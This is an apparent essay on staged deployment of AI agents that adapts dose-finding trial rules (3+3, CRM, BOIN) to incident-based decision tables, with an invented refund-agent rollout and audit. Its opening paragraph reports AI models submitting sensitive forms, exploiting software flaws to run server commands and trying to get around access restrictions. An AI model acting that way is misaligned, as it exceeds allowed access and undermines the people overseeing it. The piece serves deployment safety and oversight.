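Using a separate table for each class of event prevents an unwanted form submission from counting as much as a break-in. Anthropic made this distinction in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers the submission of sensitive forms, the use of basic software flaws to run commands on servers, and attempts to get around access restrictions. The company considers these significantly less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents and describes their real-world impact as minimal. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log all such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

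Each class also needs its own limit, and the developer should follow the most cautious of the resulting decisions. For example, it might accept one minor event per 100 sessions, one serious event per 10,000, and one grave event per 10 million. This is safer than using a single weighted score, in which a long run without minor events could offset a grave one. But each extra list adds false alarms. If three independent lists each wrongly trigger a step back in 10% of acceptable deployments, at least one of them will do so in about 27%.

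Early in a stage, the statistics alone justify stepping back after a single grave event, so this decision can be a row in the table and needs no override. With a limit of 1 in 10 million sessions and the same 20% rule as before, one event is enough to step back at any point in the first 2.2 million sessions, because a stage at the limit would probably not have had one so soon. Bishop and colleagues make the same point about a car that has a serious accident in its first 100,000 kilometres when the target is one per 100 million kilometres.

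The argument weakens as sessions accumulate. After 7 million sessions, a stage whose rate of grave events is exactly at the limit has a 50% chance of having had at least one. If each such event permanently closed a stage, every service that was popular enough would eventually close, however safe it was. Stepping back can also do harm, for instance if a hospital loses a tool that detects sepsis cases its staff would miss.

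A temporary override avoids most of these problems. After any grave event, the developer steps back at once and completes an investigation by a fixed deadline. If it finds a cause that could easily recur, it keeps the stage closed until it fixes the fault, even if the count alone would allow a return. If it finds no such cause, the boundary list applies again, with the event still in the count. The stage would then stay closed if the event came early, but might reopen if it came after 7 million sessions.

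The override also gives the developer a strong reason to describe a grave event as serious, so someone outside the release team should classify incidents by their potential harm. The Philadelphia tip was minor in actual harm because a spam filter stopped it. If the filter had let it through, detectives might have spent days on a false lead in a murder case, which most reviewers would probably call serious.

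## Judging the cells: a worked audit of a staged rollout

Once a developer has written down a decision for every count, an auditor can check those decisions against one another. Many faults are contradictions within the rule, so the auditor can find them without knowing how safe the AI system is. The auditor needs to do some calculation to find out whether a consistent rule is too strict or too lenient.

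### Seven tests

Advancing is the boldest decision in a deployment protocol and stepping back is the strictest, with holding in between. A sound decision table should meet these conditions:

- Every count that the rollout can reach has exactly one decision.
- For a given number of sessions, more events never lead to a bolder decision.
- The same number of events among more sessions never leads to a stricter decision.
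- The rule is coherent, so it never advances right after an event or steps back right after an event-free observation.
- The same totals lead to the same decision whatever order the events came in, unless the protocol gives a reason.
- No decision leaves the rollout at a dead end, where nobody knows what happens next.
- The protocol states the largest number of events it will tolerate at one stage.

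Even well-known rules can fail the first test. The usual description of the 3+3 doesn't give a single decision at 1/6, because the decision depends on whether anyone has already received the next dose. Norris and Triska had to add that condition.

The FDA's reviewers found a worse problem in the general version of BOIN, where designers can set in advance how likely a dose is to be too low, on target or too high. Some choices of these probabilities put the lower boundary above the upper one. Suppose the target is 25%, and the designers give the dose a 10% chance of being on target and a 45% chance of each alternative. For three patients, the formulas give a lower boundary of 98.5% and an upper one below zero, so at 1/3 investigators would have to escalate and de-escalate at once. The default version gives the three cases equal probabilities, which prevents this. For other settings, BOIN's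 developers now recommend a numerical search whenever the boundaries cross.

The reachable counts also include some that nobody planned. Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Deviation from Planned Cohort Size and Operating Characteristics*, note that cohort sizes in phase I trials often deviate from the protocol. A developer's batch of 50 sessions may likewise end at 43 because some logs are missing. Norris and Triska's program handles this by accepting cohorts of one, two or three patients, which also lets investigators lower the dose without waiting for a third patient.

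BOIN with its default settings always meets the two conditions about more events and more sessions, because it compares x/n with fixed boundaries, and x/n rises with every event and falls with every clean session. A protocol written clause by clause can easily break these conditions, for example if someone adds a special procedure for very bad results without checking the neighbouring cells.

Dead ends are most likely at the edges of the table. In BOIN, the interval design from *Bayesian Decision-optimal Interval Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials* (Liu and Yuan, 2013), investigators stay at the lowest dose when its toxicity rate calls for a lower one, because no lower one exists. A separate elimination rule can end such a trial, but a developer who copied only the interval rule would keep the first stage running no matter how many incidents it had.

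The protocol also needs to state the maximum number of tolerated events separately, because the threshold for stepping back doesn't set that maximum. If the rule is "step back at three events" but the developer checks the count only after each batch of 50 sessions, all 50 could go wrong before anyone acts.

None of these tests would detect a rule that is merely too cautious, and a table with "hold" in every cell would pass most of them. Norris and Triska therefore counted some cautious decisions among those that investigators would regret. One example is moving to a lower dose after at most one toxicity at the current dose, then finding that fewer than a sixth of the patients at the lower dose have had a toxicity.

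### Coherence and its critics

Coherence is the most disputed of the seven conditions. Cheung (2005), in *Coherence principles in dose-finding studies*, proposed it for ethical reasons. Park and Liu (2020), in *On the coherence of model-based dose-finding designs for drug combination trials*, write the condition as

Pr(Xₙ₊₁ > Xₙ | Yₙ = 1) = 0 and Pr(Xₙ₊₁ < Xₙ | Yₙ = 0) = 0,

where Xₙ is the dose given to patient n, and Yₙ is 1 if that patient has a toxicity and 0 otherwise. The appeal is obvious, since few doctors would want to tell a new patient that the last one was harmed and that the next dose will be higher.

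CRM is coherent if the trial starts at the model's initial estimate of the best dose. This helps explain the trial that Oron and Hoff describe, in which the model recommended a higher dose right after two toxicities in two patients. The investigators had started at the lowest of 15 doses, while the model's initial estimate was the tenth. The two toxicities lowered the estimate, but it was still above the dose those patients had received.

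Interval designs break the condition much more often when investigators treat one patient at a time. Wages, Iasonos and colleagues (2020), in *Coherence principles in interval-based dose finding*, simulated a trial of 36 patients under BOIN and the keyboard design, and 13 of the 36 decisions were incoherent under each. They then generated 100 random drugs and simulated 1,000 trials of 30 patients for each drug. Under either design, a trial had more than a 75% chance of at least one incoherent decision.

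The following invented trial shows how this happens. It uses BOIN with a 30% target, so investigators escalate at or below 23.6% and de-escalate above 35.8%.

| Patient | Dose | Toxicity | Count at that dose | Next patient's dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lower | no | 0/1 | upper |
| 2 | upper | yes | 1/1 | lower |
| 3 | lower | no | 0/2 | upper |
| 4 | upper | no | 1/2 | lower (incoherent) |
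| 5 | lower | no | 0/3 | upper |
| 6 | upper | yes | 2/3 | lower |
| 7 | lower | no | 0/4 | upper |
| 8 | upper | no | 2/4 | lower (incoherent) |
| 9 | lower | yes | 1/5 | upper (incoherent) |

Liu and Yuan had defended such decisions years earlier. They call Cheung's condition "short-memory" coherence and prefer a "long-memory" version, which forbids escalating when the toxicity rate among all patients at the current dose is above the target, and de-escalating when it is below. They prove that BOIN meets this condition with its default settings. They argue that results from the latest two or three patients vary a great deal by chance, and that doctors would rather judge a dose by everyone who has taken it.

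This defence works well for patients 4 and 8, because half the people who had taken the upper dose had been harmed, and one good result doesn't change that. It is much weaker for patient 9. A rate of 1/5 may be a good reason to think the lower dose is tolerable, but the next patient receives the upper dose, where two of four people had toxicities. Long-memory coherence permits this because it depends only on results at the current dose. An auditor should therefore worry more about advancing right after an event than about stepping back right after a clean observation.

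Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Liu and Yuan invented BOIN, and O'Quigley, who helped introduce CRM, is a co-author of the paper by Wages and colleagues.

For an AI deployment, the original condition has almost no effect if the exposure unit is a single session, because one more clean session satisfies it. Holding for much longer would often be hard to justify. Suppose a stage with a 2% limit has had one event in 400 sessions, and it happened in the last session. If the true rate were exactly 2%, the chance of seeing one event or fewer would be only 0.3%, so the low cumulative rate is a good reason to advance. Coherence would be more useful if it required the developer to investigate the latest event before advancing, and then decide by the cumulative rate.

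A protocol can also become incoherent when its limits change. Wheeler (2016), in *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control*, studied a design that chooses each dose so that it has a fixed probability of being too high. That design is coherent, but some versions raise the probability during the trial regardless of the results, and these can escalate the dose after a toxicity. A developer whose risk limit loosens automatically every month could likewise advance just after an incident, if the limit had loosened by more than the incident raised the estimated risk.

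When a deployment can grow in several directions, it can also be hard to tell whether a change is a step back. For example, a developer might respond to an incident by cutting an agent's users from 1,000 to 100 while giving it permission to delete files. Park and Liu face the same problem in trials that combine two drugs, where one dose goes up and the other down. They call a design strongly coherent if it never moves to a truly more toxic combination after a toxicity, and weakly coherent if it never moves to one that its model estimates to be more toxic. A developer can check only the weak version, since nobody knows the true risks. The protocol could avoid the problem by forbidding any new permission until the developer has dealt with the latest event.

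### An invented rollout

This rollout and its numbers are fictional. A company wants to release an AI agent that handles customer refunds, with more customers and higher payment limits at each stage. Reviewers read sessions in batches of 50, and the company accepts events in at most 2% of sessions. Its draft protocol has four clauses.

- After a batch with no events, advance.
- After one or two events, review a second batch. Advance if that batch has no events, and otherwise step back.
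- After three or four events, step back.
- After five or more events, convene a review.

Most people would probably approve this rule at a glance, because its responses become more serious as the number of events rises. The auditor now writes it as a decision table.

| Events so far at this stage | After 50 sessions | After 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | advance | cannot occur |
| 1 | hold, review 50 more | advance |
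| 2 | hold, review 50 more | advance after 2 then 0, step back after 1 then 1 |
| 3 or 4 | step back | step back |
| 5 or more | "convene a review" | step back |

The cell 2/100 contains two decisions. A company widens the deployment if it sees two events in the first batch and none in the second, but narrows it if it sees one in each. If the event rate is constant at p, every sequence of 100 sessions with two events has probability p²(1 − p)⁹⁸, so the order of the events contains no information about the rate.

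A clean second batch is weak evidence that the agent has improved, because a batch of 50 would be clean 36% of the time even if the true rate stayed at 2%. The company would have a stronger case if engineers had repaired a fault between the batches. The protocol should then include the repair as a condition, and the company would have to decide whether the first batch still counts.

The same cell also fails the test about more sessions. A company with two events in its first 50 sessions holds, but a company with one event in each of two batches steps back, even though its two events are spread over 100 sessions.

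The other defect is at 5/50 and above. "Convene a review" leaves open whether the agent keeps working until the review is over, who attends, and what they may decide. If the agent keeps working, it stays in wider use after five events than after three, even though five is the worse result. It is also unclear from the draft whether five events in the second batch call for a review. The table has "step back" there, based on the second clause.

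The rule does pass the coherence test if the auditor applies the test to whole batches, because the rule advances only after a clean batch and steps back only after a batch with at least one event.

### The repair

The auditor proposes that two or more events in the first batch should always mean stepping back. The table becomes much simpler.

| Events so far at this stage | After 50 sessions | After 100 sessions |
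|---|---|---|
| 0 | advance | cannot occur |
| 1 | hold, review 50 more | advance |
| 2 or more | step back | step back |

The company now steps back as soon as the second event happens, because no later result in the batch could change the decision. If the true event rate is 4%, this ends the first batch after about 37 sessions on average instead of 50. It also limits each attempt at the stage to two known events, though sessions that reviewers haven't read yet may contain more. The company can still hold its review, but only after stepping back. The protocol must also specify that stepping back from the first stage means switching the agent off.

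To calculate how often each rule advances, let aₖ be the probability of exactly k events in 50 sessions. If events are independent, which clustered incidents would not be,

aₖ = C(50, k) pᵏ(1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k sessions from 50. The draft advances with probability a₀ + (a₁ + a₂)a₀, and the repaired rule with probability a₀ + a₁a₀. The difference is a₂a₀, the chance of two events followed by a clean batch.

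The company could also remove the contradiction by keeping the second batch after one or two events and advancing whenever the total is at most two in 100. This adds a₁², the probability of one event in each batch, to the draft's probability. The table below calls this rule the lenient repair.

| True event rate | Draft advances | Repaired rule advances | Lenient repair advances | Five or more events in the first batch |
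|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 94.9% | 93.1% | 98.7% | under 0.001% |
| 2% | 56.7% | 49.9% | 70.5% | 0.3% |
| 4% | 20.1% | 16.5% | 27.4% | 4.9% |

Both repairs give 2/100 a single decision, provided the lenient one also replaces "convene a review" with "step back". The tests can't show which repair is better, because that depends on how the company weighs delaying a safe agent against using a dangerous one more widely.

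### Is the repair worth the delay?

At a true rate of 0.5%, a quarter of the limit, the stricter repair holds back about 1.9 more stages in every 100. If each unnecessary step back takes four weeks, this adds an average of half a day per stage. The delays add up over a long rollout. An agent with a 0.5% event rate at all four stages would get through them without stepping back 81% of the time under the draft and 75% of the time under the repaired rule.

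In return, the repair stops about 3.6 more of every 100 stages whose true rate is 4%. If one stage in ten is that dangerous and the rest have a rate of 0.5%, the company delays about 4.7 safe stages for every dangerous advance it prevents. The repair is worthwhile if one dangerous advance does at least 4.7 times as much harm as one needless step back. That seems likely for an agent that can send money, but the company might reasonably choose the lenient version for an agent that only drafts replies for an employee to check.

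Neither repair changes the most important decision, which is to advance at 0/50. An agent with a 4% event rate gets through its first batch without an event 13% of the time, and both rules then advance it. Changing the other cells can't bring the chance of a dangerous advance below 13%. The company would need 149 clean sessions to show with 95% confidence that the event rate is below 2%, so 50 clean sessions are weak evidence for advancing. If it required 100 clean sessions, with no second chance, an agent with a 4% event rate would advance only 1.7% of the time, but one with a 0.5% rate would advance only 61% of the time. An auditor who checked the table only for contradictions would have approved the cell at 0/50.

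### What 1,000 simulated runs would have shown

Suppose the company had only simulated its draft, using 1,000 runs. A result near 50% would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. At a true rate of 2%, the company would find that roughly 57% of stages advance, which wouldn't look suspicious for a system exactly at its limit.

At that rate, 20.6% of stages reach the contradictory cell, 2/100, and about a third of them advance while the others step back. The average combines the two groups. Someone who also simulated the repaired rule would probably notice that it advances less often, since the 6.8-point difference is about three times its standard error. They would still need the table to discover that the draft treated identical totals differently.

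The undefined cell is harder to detect, because one cell can't move the average by more than the chance of reaching it. At a true rate of 2%, about three runs in 1,000 have five or more events in the first batch. No one reviews simulated runs, so the programmer has to enter some decision for these. The average is 56.7% if none of them advance and 57.0% if all of them do, a difference of a fifth of the standard error.

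At a true rate of 4%, about 49 runs in 1,000 reach the undefined cell, and the same choice changes the average from 20.1% to 25.0%. That difference is large enough to see, but only by running the simulation both ways, which nobody is likely to do unless they have already noticed the gap in the protocol. The auditor should ask the programmer to list every decision that is in the code but not in the protocol.

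### The audit record

An auditor's findings are of little use if nobody can later tell which rule the company adopted and why. The record should contain the final table, the averages calculated from it, the event rates used to calculate them, and the version of the protocol. The version matters because the FDA's approval of BOIN applies only to the last revision its reviewers received, and only with equal probabilities for the three toxicity rates. A developer who borrows another version can't rely on that approval.

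The most informative part of the record is the list of changed cells. For the invented rollout, it would look like this.

| Cell | Draft | Repaired | Chance of reaching it under the draft, at 2% and at 4% | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/50 | hold | step back | 18.6% and 27.6% | two events now have the same result in any order |
| 2/100 | advance or step back | step back | 20.6% and 10.9% | the order contains no information about a constant rate |
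| 5/50 or more | "convene a review" | step back, then review | 0.3% and 4.9% | the draft could leave the agent running |

BOIN has a real entry of this kind. MD Anderson's *Modify the decision from de-escalation to stay when observing 1 DLT* describes an option that changes one cell, 1/3, from "de-escalate" to "stay" when the target is between 25 and 27.9%. The formula gives "de-escalate" because one toxicity in three patients is slightly more likely at a toxicity rate of 35% (44.4%) than at 25% (42.2%). The option gives "stay" because doctors have long stayed at the same dose after this result under the 3+3. According to the note, the change has a very minor impact on the operating characteristics.

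This short entry records which cell changed, its old and new values, and the reason for the change. The reason is custom rather than evidence, but a safety board can at least see that and object. An audit record should also quantify the change's effect.

After any later change, the company should repeat both the tests and the calculation, as Yap and colleagues did for the Viola trial.

### Who may override the table

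The record also has to cover decisions that depart from the table. Oron and Hoff describe a cancer trial, published by Mathew and colleagues in 2004, that shows what happens without such a record. The trial used CRM with six doses and a 30% target. The first six patients received the third dose, and none had a dose-limiting toxicity. The investigators then jumped to the sixth dose, where three of four patients had one. They went down to the fourth dose, where five of six did, and then back to the third, where three of six did. By the end, half of the 22 patients had had a dose-limiting toxicity.

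Oron and Hoff recalculated the model and found that it pointed to the second dose, both for the last group of patients and as the final recommendation. The investigators chose the third dose in both cases and never tried the second. The model's final estimates of the toxicity rate were 28% for the second dose and 43% for the third. The investigators may have had a good reason, since only three of the 12 patients at the third dose (25%) had toxicities. But when Oron and Hoff asked the trial's consulting statistician about the overrides, he couldn't recall the circumstances.

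Who may override the decision table should depend on whether the override holds back the deployment or advances it. Anyone responsible for the agent should be able to pause the rollout or move it back immediately and explain afterwards, because a needless pause usually does less harm than a delay during an incident. An override that advances the rollout against the table should need the agreement of a named person outside the release team. Before the deployment widens, that person should record the count, the table's decision, the reason for departing from it and the date the exception ends.

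Even occasional overrides can undo a repair. At a true rate of 4%, the repaired rule steps back 83.5% of the time. If managers overrode one in 23 of those decisions, without being able to tell dangerous stages from safe ones, the agent would advance as often as under the draft. If they overrode one in five, it would advance 33% of the time, twice as often as the approved table implies. Managers with good information about each incident might do better. The company can check this by recording what happened after each override, and it should recalculate the averages with the actual override rate before asking anyone to approve the next stage.
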